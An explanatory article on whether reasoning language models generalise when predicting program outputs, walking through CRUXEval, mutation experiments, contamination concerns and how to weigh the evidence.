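# Do recent reasoning models generalise to unfamiliar programs, or only solve familiar ones?

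## What does it mean for a model to generalise to unfamiliar programs?

Developers train large language models to continue text, using a very large collection of writing that includes a great deal of source code. These models can write programs, find faults in them, and state what a program returns on a given input without running it, a task known as output prediction. Reasoning models, which developers began to release in late 2024, do this almost perfectly for short programs. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2025) found that three reasoning models did so even for programs that the researchers had altered or generated at random. Researchers disagree about whether such scores show a general ability to work out what code does, or only success on code that resembles the training data.

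### Output prediction and its scoring

Take a program of three lines:

```python
def f(s):
    s = s + s
    return "b" + s + "a"
```

On the input `"hi"`, the second line doubles the string to `"hihi"`, and the third adds a "b" at the front and an "a" at the end, so the correct answer is `"bhihia"`. The model has no Python interpreter, so it must generate this answer as text, working only from the text of the program and its input.

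Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) built *CRUXEval*, which became the standard test, from 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input. They generated the functions by giving Code Llama 34B, a code-writing model from Meta, the name of one of 69 string, dictionary and list operations built into Python, and asking for a function that used it, along with five test inputs. From the resulting 102,000 functions, they removed any that used floating-point arithmetic, imported libraries or randomness, or ran for more than two seconds, to leave only those a good programmer could work through in a minute or so without notes. They drew the 800 at random from the remaining functions.

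These functions are easy, but GPT-4, the best model of the time, got them wrong fairly often. One of them strips any trailing a's from a string and then any trailing e's. Given `"xxxxaaee"`, it returns `"xxxxaa"`, because the string ends in e and the first step removes nothing. GPT-4 answered `"xxxx"`. It scored 81% on the whole test when prompted to write out its steps. Two years later, *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) reported about 99% for both OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the 684 functions that suited its experiment.

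These percentages are values of pass@1, the probability that a single answer from the model is right. The measure comes from tests of code writing, where Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. If a model produces n answers to a problem and c of them are right, the chance that at least one of k answers drawn from the n is right equals

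pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For k = 1 the formula shrinks to c/n, and the reported score is the average of c/n over all problems. Yang and colleagues took five answers per program, so four right answers out of five count as 0.8.

Pass@1 is an average, so a model that scores 80% may solve the same four-fifths of the programs every time, or it may solve every program on 80% of attempts. GPT-4 was somewhere between the two. It failed all ten attempts on 54 of the 800 functions, which accounts for roughly a third of its errors.

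Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, developers changed how they train models. A traditional model learns to continue text and then to follow instructions, and it will show intermediate steps if the prompt asks for them. A reasoning model gets further training, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers, typically correct ones. It then writes a long chain of steps before answering, without any prompting. The steps help because each new word depends on all the text so far, so a value written down at one step is available at the next. Spiess and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small traditional model, predicted 36% of outputs correctly, while a version that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further on the written reasoning of its own model R1 reached 65%. The two kinds of model differ in more than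 whether they show steps. Yang and colleagues gave their traditional models a worked example and told them to go step by step, but gave the reasoning models neither.

### Three sources of a right answer

A model can arrive at a correct output in more than one way. Consider a function that returns part of a list, from position `start` up to but not including position `end` (Python counts positions from 0):

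```python
def slice(items, start, end):
    out = []
    for i in range(len(items)):
        if i >= start and i < end:
            out.append(items[i])
    return out
```

Yang and colleagues illustrate mutation, a small edit that changes what a program computes, with a function similar to this one, which selects items from a list by position. Given the list `[10, 20, 30, 40, 50]`, start 2 and end 5, the function returns `[30, 40, 50]`. Changing `>=` to `>` in the comparison with the start position excludes position 2, so the function returns `[40, 50]`.

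A model might reproduce the answer to this exact example from its training data, which is recall. It might recognise the function as the familiar slice operation and give what slicing normally gives, which is pattern matching. Or it might go through the loop, test each position against the condition as written, and collect the items that pass, which is execution. The table shows what each method would produce for a new input, `[7, 8, 9, 6]` with start 1 and end 3.

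| Source of the answer | Original function, stored input | Original function, new input | Mutated function, stored input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | `[30, 40, 50]` | no stored answer | `[30, 40, 50]` (wrong) |
| Pattern matching | `[30, 40, 50]` | `[8, 9]` | `[30, 40, 50]` (wrong) |
| Execution | `[30, 40, 50]` | `[8, 9]` | `[40, 50]` |

Recall, pattern matching and execution all give the same answer on the original function with the stored input, so a high score on familiar material can't show which one a model used. Recall fails once the input changes. Pattern matching still works with a new input, but fails when a function resembles a well-known one and does something else. Execution fails if the model makes one mistake among hundreds of steps, or if it faithfully follows Python's usual rules after someone has changed them.

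The boundaries are less clear than the table implies. A model that goes through the loop must have learned from examples what `append` does, so even execution relies on familiar patterns, though these are single operations rather than whole functions. A wrong answer also doesn't always show how the model reached it. A model that matched the code to "remove the a's and e's at the end" would be expected to answer `"xxxx"`, as GPT-4 did, but a model that executed the two instructions in the wrong order would have given the same answer.

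### Unfamiliar in which respect?

Researchers call a test item in-distribution if it resembles what the model was trained on, and out-of-distribution if it does not. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction precise by treating the training data and the test data as probability distributions over items and measuring the total variation distance between them. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of items. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap.

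The distance between test programs and training data depends entirely on how we describe the programs. If we describe them by their exact text, a freshly generated program is almost certainly absent from the training data, and a test made of such programs is at or near distance 1. If we describe the same programs only by their length or the operations they contain, they may be indistinguishable from the training data, at distance 0. Dropping detail from a description can shrink this distance but never increase it. So anyone who calls a program "out-of-distribution" needs to say in what respect it differs from the training data. Zhao and colleagues split the distance into task, length and format.

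A model can fail on a task that is unfamiliar in only one respect. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on two operations on strings of letters: replacing each letter with the one thirteen places further on in the alphabet, and moving every letter one position to the left. The training data contained three of the four possible ordered pairs of these operations. The models wrote out a perfect solution every time on pairs from training, but in only 0.01% of cases on the missing pair, which moved the letters twice. These models had learned nothing else, so the figure cannot be assumed to hold for a model trained on a large part of the internet. A large distance from the training data also does not by itself predict failure. Zhao and colleagues prove an upper limit on test error that rises with this distance, but once the distance passes one half, the limit is higher than the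 largest possible error and so no longer rules out any level of error.

A coding problem can be unfamiliar in six important ways, and the slice function can illustrate each. The program may be new, for example because someone has changed the comparison or sampled code at random from a grammar. The program may be the same but the input new, such as unusual values, or text where the function expects a number, which causes an error. The run may be longer, with a list of a thousand items instead of five. The rules of the language may differ, for example if the prompt redefines `>` to mean "less than". The language may be one in which people have published little code. Or the task may change from predicting the output to giving the value of `i` halfway through the run, or to writing the function itself. A model may handle one of these changes and fail at another, and evidence about one is at best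 weak evidence about the rest.

### Checking without the training data

Outsiders can seldom search a model's training data to find out whether a test is unfamiliar. The main worry is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in that data. For example, Gu and colleagues published CRUXEval in 2024, so the training data of any later model may include it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 for what they disclose. The average was 41, down 17 points in a year, and companies tended to do badly on training data in particular. Alibaba and DeepSeek scored 26 and 32, even though both let anyone download their models. They made two of the three reasoning models that Yang and colleagues tested, and the third came from OpenAI, which does not publish its training data either.

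In *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*, Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026) describe a competition they ran in which entrants were given a model and a code file and had to judge whether the file had been in the model's training data. The winning method ranked a training file above an unseen one about 77% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and the other methods did so 56% to 60% of the time. Entrants could also inspect the models' internal workings, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model such as GPT-5.2.

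Contamination is hard to rule out even when the training data are public. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words or code. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a common test of writing short Python programs, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the competition site Codeforces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Training models on duplicates of half a test often raised scores on the other half too, but mostly did not raise scores on related tests. None of these tests involves output prediction, but the same problem applies there. A model may in effect have practised an item that does not appear word for word in its training data,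 and there is no sharp line between contamination and mere similarity. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) found that only 58 of 177 papers discussed contamination as a threat to their results, though the share rose from 19% in 2023 to 42% in 2025.

One way around this problem is to train a small model on data the researchers control, as Zhao and colleagues did. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) takes the same approach because true out-of-distribution data are hard to define for models with vast training sets. The researchers trained a model only on simple stories without typing errors, then introduced errors into the stories. The results are clear, but they concern toy models. Studies of large models have to rely on proxies for unfamiliarity.

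Researchers use three methods to find programs that are unfamiliar to a model. The simplest is to choose a rare programming language, because if people have published little code in it, the model cannot have trained on much of it. The second is to use problems that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. The model cannot have seen these problems in training, but it may have seen others of the same type, and Yang and colleagues suspect that code written after the cutoff follows much the same patterns as code written before it. The third is to generate programs at random. Yang and colleagues built a small language for processing lists, whose rules allow so many combinations that a program drawn at random is unlikely to exist anywhere else, although each of its parts is an ordinary list operation.

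### Why the answer matters

People use benchmark scores to predict how a model will handle code that hasn't been written yet, and these predictions can be wrong. Gu and colleagues compared Code Llama 34B with two models of the same size, WizardCoder and Phind, whose developers had trained them further on data derived from OpenAI's GPT models. Both beat Code Llama by more than 20 points on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, but showed no comparable gain on CRUXEval.

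Output prediction also matters in daily work. Spiess and colleagues point out that developers need to predict what code will do when they diagnose a failure, reorganise a program or add to it. When they diagnose a failure, the code isn't doing what it looks as if it should do. The mutated slice function, for example, has a common off-by-one bug, with `>` where `>=` belongs. A model that executes the code will report `[40, 50]`, which exposes the bug, whereas a model that matches patterns will report `[30, 40, 50]`, the output the programmer already expected.

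## How did recent models do on mutated and synthetic programs?

The slice function and its mutant come from an experiment that Yang and colleagues, at MIT and Brown University, published in April 2025. They asked ten models to predict the outputs of ordinary programs, of mutants made from them, and of programs sampled at random from a grammar. Seven were traditional models: two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder (released in November 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder (released in autumn 2024). The other three were reasoning models from the first three months of 2025: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. When shown a mutant, the traditional models often answered with the original program's output, but the reasoning models hardly ever did.

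### Common, random and contest programs

Yang and colleagues wanted one set of programs that would be familiar to every model. They prompted GPT-4o to name 100 common list operations, such as merging two lists or taking a slice of one, and added ten sorting algorithms and two search algorithms by hand. GPT-4o then wrote a Python function and three inputs for each of the 112 operations, which makes 336 problems. They instructed it to spell out the logic and make little use of Python's built-in functions, so that the functions would not be trivial. The functions in this set, called LLM-List, have plain names such as `binary_search`, and similar ones are common in textbooks and code repositories. GPT-4o is also one of the ten models in the experiment, so it was tested here on functions it had written.

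For unfamiliar programs, they used their small list-processing language, a domain-specific language (DSL), meaning one built for a single kind of task. They adapted a program sampler from *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search* (Fijalkow, Lagarde and colleagues, 2021). The sampler uses a grammar, a set of rules for building each kind of expression. For example, a list can be one of the function's inputs, an empty list, another list with an item appended, or another list with its first item removed. The sampler starts with a single empty slot for the result and picks a rule at random to fill it. Most rules open new slots, which the sampler fills in the same way until none are left. If it picks "remove the first item", then "append", then the number 2 and the input `a1`, the resulting program appends 2 to its input and drops the first item, so `[4, 0, 5]` becomes `[0,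 5, 2]`.

The real programs are larger, with expressions nested four or five levels deep. Conditionals, and maps that apply an operation to every item of a list, had five times the weight of most other rules, so the programs branch and loop fairly often. Yang and colleagues threw out programs that crashed, didn't use one of their inputs, or returned the same output for every input. A translator turned the rest into ordinary Python with uninformative variable names. They selected 100 of the several thousand valid programs for the DSL-List set, spread evenly over lengths from 4 to 24 lines, with three random inputs each.

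One of these programs takes two lists, `a1` and `a2`. It puts `a1` inside a new list, removes the last and first items of `a2`, replaces the inner list with its item at position 3, and appends 2 to `a2`. Two conditionals, one inside a loop, then determine what it returns. With `[2, 0, 3, 1, 4]` and `[0, 5, 3]` as inputs, it returns `[1]`. The changes to `a2` don't affect the result for these inputs, but a model can't detect that without following the code, and the program has no recognisable purpose that would help it guess the result.

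People wrote the remaining programs. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) had already turned solutions from LeetCode, a website that runs programming contests, into output-prediction problems. They dated each problem so that a model could be tested on problems from before and after its knowledge cutoff. Their output-prediction set stopped at November 2023, too early for the newer models, so Yang and colleagues collected their own. It has 184 problems from May to August 2023, before the cutoffs of all ten models, and 190 from August 2024 to January 2025, after all the cutoffs. For each contest question, they took up to three solutions from the top 20 in the rankings and paired each solution with one input. They allowed programs of up to 800 characters, compared with 500 in LiveCodeBench.

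### Making a mutant

Mutation comes from software testing, where programmers use it to find out how good their tests are. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small fault, and the tests should catch as many of the faulty copies as possible. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) calls a mutant "killed" once at least one test detects it. Yang and colleagues use the same edits to obtain new programs, and each program's input serves as the test. Their procedure runs as follows for each program and input:

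1. Make every mutant that a single edit can produce. An edit changes an arithmetic operator (`+` to `-`), a comparison (`<` to `<=`), a logical operator (`and` to `or`), a keyword (`continue` to `break`) or a number (1 to 0).
2. Run each mutant on the input, and discard it if it crashes.
3. Discard it also if it gives the same output as the original.
4. Of the mutants left, keep the one whose line coverage, meaning the set of lines that actually run, is most similar to the original's. If several tie, pick one at random.
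5. If no mutant is left, drop the problem from the original set as well, so that every original has a partner.

Binary search, one of the functions in LLM-List, shows what these checks do. The algorithm finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle and then discarding the half that can't contain the item. With the variables renamed, the code is:

```python
def binary_search(items, target):
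    lo, hi = 0, len(items) - 1
    while lo <= hi:
        mid = lo + (hi - lo) // 2
        if items[mid] == target:
            return mid
        elif items[mid] < target:
            lo = mid + 1
        else:
            hi = mid - 1
    return -1
```

Suppose we search for 5 in `[1, 3, 5]`. At the start, `lo` is 0 and `hi` is 2, so the function checks position 1. The value there is 3, which is too small, so the function sets `lo` to 2. Now `lo` and `hi` are both 2, and the loop test `lo <= hi` still holds. The function checks position 2, where the value is 5, and returns 2.

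Changing `len(items) - 1` to `len(items) + 1` doesn't change the answer, so the procedure discards that mutant. Changing `hi - lo` to `hi + lo` sends the function to position 4 of a three-item list, and it crashes. Changing `lo <= hi` to `lo < hi` gives a usable mutant. The loop now stops as soon as `lo` and `hi` meet, before the function checks position 2, so the function returns -1, meaning the item isn't there. It runs the same lines as the original except for the final return.

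The coverage check is meant to keep the mutant about as hard as the original. Without it, an edit could make the first condition always true, and the program might return on its second line. With the check, much worse performance on the mutant is hard to attribute to extra difficulty. The match is only approximate, because coverage records which lines run but not how many times, so a mutated loop may run more times than the original.

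### Correctness and reversion

Each model saw the original and the mutant in separate sessions, never side by side. For binary search, the scoring of its answers looks like this:

| Program shown | Answers 2 | Answers -1 | Answers anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (`<=`) | correct | reversion | other error |
| Mutant (`<`) | reversion | correct | other error |

Reversion means answering with the output of the other version. Correctness and reversion are each measured on originals and on mutants. Reversion on mutants is the most informative measure, because recall and pattern matching both lead to it. The models had instructions to follow the code as written, including any mistakes, so an answer of 2 doesn't count as a helpful correction. *When Names Disappear* (2025) describes a closely related error on unchanged programs with new inputs, where GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick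 sometimes gave the output for the old input.

Yang and colleagues left functions that return only True or False out of the reversion figures, because any wrong answer for such a function automatically matches the other version's output. The correctness figures include these functions, so the two sets of figures may not add up exactly.

They also set out how they would interpret the results. If a model did much better on originals than on mutants, and its errors on mutants were often reversions, that would fit a pattern-matching model for which only the originals are in-distribution. Similar scores on both, with little reversion, could mean either that the originals and mutants are equally familiar to the model or that it generalises from one to the other.

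### Results on the list programs

The table gives percentages for seven of the ten models and lists the traditional models first. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | LLM-List, original | LLM-List, mutant | Reversion on LLM-List mutants | DSL-List, original | DSL-List, mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 85.4 | 31.6 | 55.5 | 24.6 | 24.2 |
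| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 91.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 45.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 99.6 | 73.4 | 26.1 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 80.1 | 16.0 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 100.0 | 95.7 | 3.0 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 0.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| o3-mini | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.5 |

On the original LLM-List functions, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, GPT-4o and the reasoning models all score at least 99.6%. After one small edit to each program, GPT-4o's score drops by 20 points and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's by 26, while o3-mini scores 99.9%, which amounts to one or two wrong answers in the whole set.

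Most of the errors on mutants were reversions, in which the model gave the original program's output. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B got 26.6% of the mutants wrong and reverted on 26.1%, while DeepSeek-Coder-33B got 62.7% wrong and reverted on 54.0%. The opposite error was rare. DeepSeek-Coder-33B gave the mutant's output for an original program 2.3% of the time, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B never did. If the models had simply made mistakes in following the code, the two kinds of error would have been about equally common. Instead, the models were answering a question about a well-known function rather than the code in the prompt.

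DeepSeek-Coder-33B, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reverted more often on longer programs. On LLM-List programs of about 15 lines, DeepSeek-Coder-33B scored 80 points lower on mutants than on originals and reverted on 77% of the mutants, although its score on the originals hardly depended on length. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini stayed close to perfect at every length.

On DSL-List, by contrast, every model scored about the same on originals and mutants, and reversion stayed in single figures in both directions, as one would expect if the models had not already learned what either version should do. The older models also did much worse on these programs. DeepSeek-Coder-7B was right on 85% of the original LLM-List functions but only about 24% of the sampled programs, and all the traditional models scored lower as the sampled programs grew longer.

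GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did better on random programs than on mutants of familiar ones. GPT-4o got 93.5% of the mutated DSL-List programs right but only 80.1% of the mutated LLM-List functions, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B got 87.2% and 73.4%. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ in content and length, but it suggests that these models could follow short list-processing code fairly well when they had no familiar function to fall back on, and that familiarity misled them on the mutants. A low score on mutants therefore doesn't always mean that a model can't execute code, since it may be able to but fall back on the familiar function anyway.

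The experiment's closest test of reasoning training is the comparison between QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which have the same maker and size. QwQ-32B reverted on 3.0% of the LLM-List mutants and scored 98% on DSL-List, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reverted on 26.1% and scored about 86%. The comparison isn't clean, because the two models had different prompts and only QwQ-32B had no limit on answer length. Yang and colleagues cut off the answers of the DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder models at 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), since anything longer had turned into endless repetition. Size also helped, though less. Among the Qwen2.5-Coder models, correctness on LLM-List mutants rose from 58.7% at 7 billion parameters to 73.4% at 32 billion.

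QwQ-32B's errors look like those of the traditional models, but there are fewer of them. It got 4.3% of the LLM-List mutants wrong, and about two-thirds of those errors were reversions. Reasoning training seems to have made reversions rare in this model without eliminating them. Only o3-mini showed no reversions on the list programs.

*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025), a separate study, also mutated the CRUXEval functions and found that scores fell. The mutations reversed operators, replaced strings with random characters of the same length, shifted numbers by up to 10, swapped the branches of conditionals, and wrapped function calls inside new functions. The models tested came from the GPT, Llama and Phi families, and the most recent from OpenAI was o1-preview, an early reasoning model from September 2024. Accuracy fell when the prompt gave the edited code, and fell further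 when it gave the original code and asked the model to imagine the edit.

Xu and colleagues take the drop on directly edited code as a strong sign of memorisation, since CRUXEval is public and their edits hardly change how much work a program does. But their controls were looser than those of Yang and colleagues. A mutant only had to finish within five seconds without an error, so it could return the same output as the original or run quite different lines. They also did not measure reversion, so a wrong answer to a mutant might be a remembered answer or just a mistake. A model might make more mistakes on a string of random characters, for example, because it may be harder to take apart than an ordinary word.

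### Contest programs before and after the cutoff

The LeetCode problems allow two comparisons at once, between originals and mutants and between old and new problems.

| Model | Before cutoff, original | Before cutoff, mutant | After cutoff, original | After cutoff, mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 46.8 | 24.0 | 34.5 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 80.4 | 68.0 | 75.8 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.2 | 69.3 | 75.4 | 67.9 |
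| GPT-4o | 91.2 | 77.9 | 89.4 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.9 | 95.8 | 98.6 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.3 | 95.8 | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| o3-mini | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

Every traditional model did worse on original programs from after the cutoff than on those from before it. DeepSeek-Coder-33B lost 12 points and GPT-4o about 2. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the scores on the older programs to memorisation. This agrees with earlier results from Jain and colleagues on other coding tasks, where a DeepSeek model and GPT-4o scored lower on LeetCode problems released after about autumn 2023.

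The lower scores on newer original programs probably weren't due to greater difficulty, which should have lowered scores on their mutants too. DeepSeek-Coder-33B scored slightly higher on the newer mutants than on the older ones (25.5% against 24.0%), as did Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and GPT-4o. Their scores fell only on the originals, as we would expect from memorisation, because a remembered answer helps with an original program but hurts or makes no difference on its mutant.

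Mutating a problem affected GPT-4o's score much more than the problem's date did. Its score differed by 2 points between old and new originals, but by 10 points between new originals and their mutants. It also reverted on 8.6% of the new mutants, more than twice its rate on the new originals, although it can't have seen these programs in training. Results like these led Yang and colleagues to suspect that code written after the training cutoff follows familiar patterns.

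One of their LeetCode mutants shows how a model could revert on a program it has never seen. The function `maximizeTheProfit` takes offers for houses in a row, each with a first house, a last house and a price, and finds the most money the seller can make without selling any house twice. In the example, the offers are 1 for house 0, 2 for houses 0 to 2, and 2 for houses 1 to 3. The best choice is the first and last offers, for a total of 3. The mutation changes `y += 1` to `y -= 1`, and the program then returns 4, the combined price of two offers that overlap. A model could wrongly answer 3 for the mutated program by reading the function's name and solving the housing problem itself instead of executing the code.

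The reasoning models scored no lower on problems from after the cutoff, and mutation lowered their scores by at most 4 points. Most of the errors DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B made on these mutants were again reversions. On the older problems, DeepSeek-R1 got 4.2% of the mutants wrong and reverted on 3.6%. The reasoning models scored so close to 100% that the LeetCode set can't show whether the new problems were harder for them than the old ones.

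### Letting the model choose

High scores on both originals and mutants could still mean either that the models generalised or that the mutants were as familiar as the originals. Yang and colleagues ran another experiment to distinguish between these explanations. They gave each model both versions of a program and one input, and asked it to pick the program it was more confident about and predict that program's output. The prompt did not say that one program was a mutant of the other. Each pair appeared twice, in opposite orders, so that a habit of picking the first program would cancel out.

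If the original and mutated versions were equally familiar, a model should pick each about half the time. On LLM-List, the reasoning models picked the original 95% to 99% of the time, GPT-4o picked it 98% of the time, and even DeepSeek-Coder-7B picked it 79% of the time. On DSL-List, all ten models were close to an even split, between 47% and 56%. Yang and colleagues conclude that mutation moved the LLM-List functions out of distribution, even for the models that correctly predicted the mutants' outputs.

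The prompt may have influenced the choice for most of the traditional models. It included a worked example in which the solver picks one of two programs because it looks like Python's standard function for capitalising a word. A model could learn from that example to pick whichever program looks familiar. But GPT-4o and the reasoning models had no example and chose the original at least as consistently as most of the others, so the example can't account for the whole effect.

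More generally, a mutant of a well-known function also looks like a function with a bug. A model might pick the original because it can check its answer against what the function is supposed to do, whether or not the mutant is far from its training data. On DSL-List, an even split shows only that the original and the mutant are equally familiar. The claim that both are unfamiliar rests on the huge number of programs the grammar can produce.

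Preferences on the LeetCode problems were almost as strong. The reasoning models picked the original in 89% to 96% of cases before the cutoff and in 85% to 89% after it. No model can have seen the later programs in training, so the models can't have picked those originals by remembering them. They must be responding to something more general, such as whether the code follows common patterns or makes sense as a solution.

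The models that sometimes picked a mutant did not always predict its output well. On LLM-List, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B correctly predicted the output of 40% of the mutants it picked. It reverted on 69% of the picked mutants that did not return True or False, compared with 26% of mutants when it saw them alone. The 69% may be too high, because a model that worked through the original but wrote down the mutant's letter would count as reverting. GPT-4o, o3-mini and QwQ-32B were right about every mutant they picked, but they picked very few. QwQ-32B picked a mutant in about 1% of its LLM-List responses, or fewer than ten.

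### How Yang and colleagues read the results

Yang and colleagues write in their summary that the latest models "exhibit strong generalization abilities on code reasoning". They are more careful when discussing the results, where they describe the scores as "consistent with" almost every interpretation they offer. These interpretations are that LLM-List is in-distribution and DSL-List is out-of-distribution, that older models rely on pattern matching, and that the newest models generalise.

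The evidence that older models match patterns is stronger than the evidence that reasoning models generalise, because it consists of specific wrong answers. When DeepSeek-Coder-33B gives the output of ordinary binary search for a program that isn't ordinary binary search, the error suggests that it matched the program to a familiar one. The evidence for generalisation consists of correct answers, and it is much harder to infer from these how a model reached them. The test programs were short list functions that had one altered symbol or were built from a few standard operations, and a model could also have answered correctly because they were still close to what it had practised in training.

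## What can near-perfect scores on such programs show?

Reasoning models' high scores on mutated and random programs have three main possible explanations. The first is that the models have learned to execute code step by step, whatever the program. The second is that the test programs are new but still close to the training data, so high scores are weak evidence of how the models would do on less similar programs. The third is that developers trained them specifically to predict program outputs.

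More than one of these readings can be true. For example, a model might have learned a general procedure because its developers had it practise output prediction. But the readings lead to conflicting expectations about how a model will do on other tests.

### The case for each reading

On all eight sets of programs that Yang and colleagues used, o3-mini scored at least 98.5%. The general-procedure reading is attractive because a single skill, going through code line by line, would account for all eight scores. The random programs are the best evidence for this reading because they contain no familiar function that a model could rely on instead.

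The argument for the small-shift reading is that these programs closely resemble ordinary code. They are short, standard Python programs that handle small values, and a mutant differs from a textbook function by one symbol. A model could do well on all of them and still fail on code that differs in more respects.

Documents as well as scores support the explanation that the models do well because they were trained on this kind of task. DeepSeek has disclosed that it trained R1 on problems of this type. In an experiment at Meta, training on records of program execution raised output-prediction scores by 29 points but left bug-fixing performance unchanged.

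The table shows what each reading would lead us to expect if a test changed in other ways.

| Change to the test | General-procedure reading | Small-shift reading | Trained-task reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual inputs, or the same program rewritten | Little change | Lower scores, more so for stranger code | Little change, if the practice was varied |
| Longer runs | A gradual fall as small slips add up | A fall beyond the lengths common in training | A fall beyond the lengths practised |
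| Redefined rules, such as `>` meaning "less than" | The model follows the new rules | The model goes back to the usual rules | The model goes back to the usual rules |
| A related task, such as giving a variable's value halfway through | About as good as output prediction | Depends on how common the task is in training | Clearly worse than output prediction |

The entry for redefined rules under the general-procedure reading assumes that "whatever the program" includes programs in an altered language. But a model might have a reliable procedure that works only for ordinary Python. Its failure under new rules would then show the limit of that procedure, not that the model lacks one.

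### Why a shared prediction settles little

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a result on the odds between two explanations, A and B:

odds after = odds before × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. Suppose, for illustration, that scores above 95% on these programs have a probability of 95% if the general-procedure reading is true and 90% if the small-shift reading is true. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so someone who began with even odds should raise their probability for the general-procedure reading from 50% to 51%. Replacing the small-shift reading with the trained-task reading gives a similar result, since a model that has practised output prediction should also do well on short Python programs.

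The same scores are strong evidence against a different idea, that the best models recognise a whole function and give its usual output. If o3-mini did this, it would have had almost no chance of getting 99.9% of the mutants right. If we put that chance at 1%, the likelihood ratio is 95, which turns even odds into a 99% probability that the idea is wrong. So the experiment nearly rules out whole-function matching for o3-mini, but it hardly helps us choose among the three readings.

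A test would be far more informative if the two readings predicted different results. If a model had an 80% chance of succeeding under redefined rules on the general-procedure reading but a 20% chance on the small-shift reading, one success would raise the probability of the general-procedure reading from 50% to 80%, and one failure would instead lower it to 20%.

### The argument from the models' choices

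Yang and colleagues don't rest their case on the scores alone. They also use the models' choices between originals and mutants to argue that the mutants were unfamiliar. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a model picks the program it is more confident about, it picks the one that is more like its training data.
2. Given a familiar list function and its mutant, the reasoning models pick the original at least 95% of the time.
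3. So the mutants are out-of-distribution for these models.
4. The same models predict the mutants' outputs correctly at least 95.7% of the time.
5. So the models generalise to out-of-distribution programs.

Premises 2 and 4 are measurements, and there is little reason to doubt them. The weak points are premise 1 and the two inferences.

Premise 1 fails if something else makes a model confident. For instance, the model might prefer the original binary search because that version does what the function is supposed to do, no matter how many faulty ones it has seen.

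A model may have seen many programs with small errors during training. Programmers often make off-by-one errors, and developers now deliberately train models on faulty code. DeepSeek's training data for R1 included 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, Meta automatically edited working functions to make them fail and had an AI agent try to repair them, according to *CWM* (2025). In about 12% of the resulting 3 million training records, the edit replaced an operator, which is also one of the edits used to make the test mutants. Meta's model was not in the experiment, and nobody outside the other companies knows how much data of this kind they use. But some training data does include code with one wrong operator, and a model could know such code well and still prefer the correct version.

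Another problem with the inference to step 3 is that a strong preference doesn't imply a large difference. A model that can detect a slight difference in familiarity may choose the original nearly every time. The results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models suggest that something like this happens. They picked the original list function 91% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 94% at 14 billion and 97% at 32 billion. All three models were tested on the same programs and probably had similar training data, so the distance between test and training is unlikely to have grown with model size. The larger models seem to have been better at detecting it.

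The even split on the random DSL-List programs shows only that originals and mutants are alike. The argument that these programs are out-of-distribution therefore depends on the size of the grammar and the older models' low scores. DeepSeek-Coder-7B, for example, scored 25% on the random programs and 85% on the familiar functions.

But the random programs may simply be harder. They nest lists, change them in place, and use names like `v1` and `a2` throughout. The 85% is also a poor baseline, because a model can get a familiar function right from its name without following the code. The mutants remove that shortcut, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B scored 32% on them, not far above its 25% on the random programs. DeepSeek-Coder-33B did worse on the mutants (37%) than on the random programs (46%). These models were bad at following both kinds of code, so their low scores on DSL-List can't be used to judge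 how far it is from their training data.

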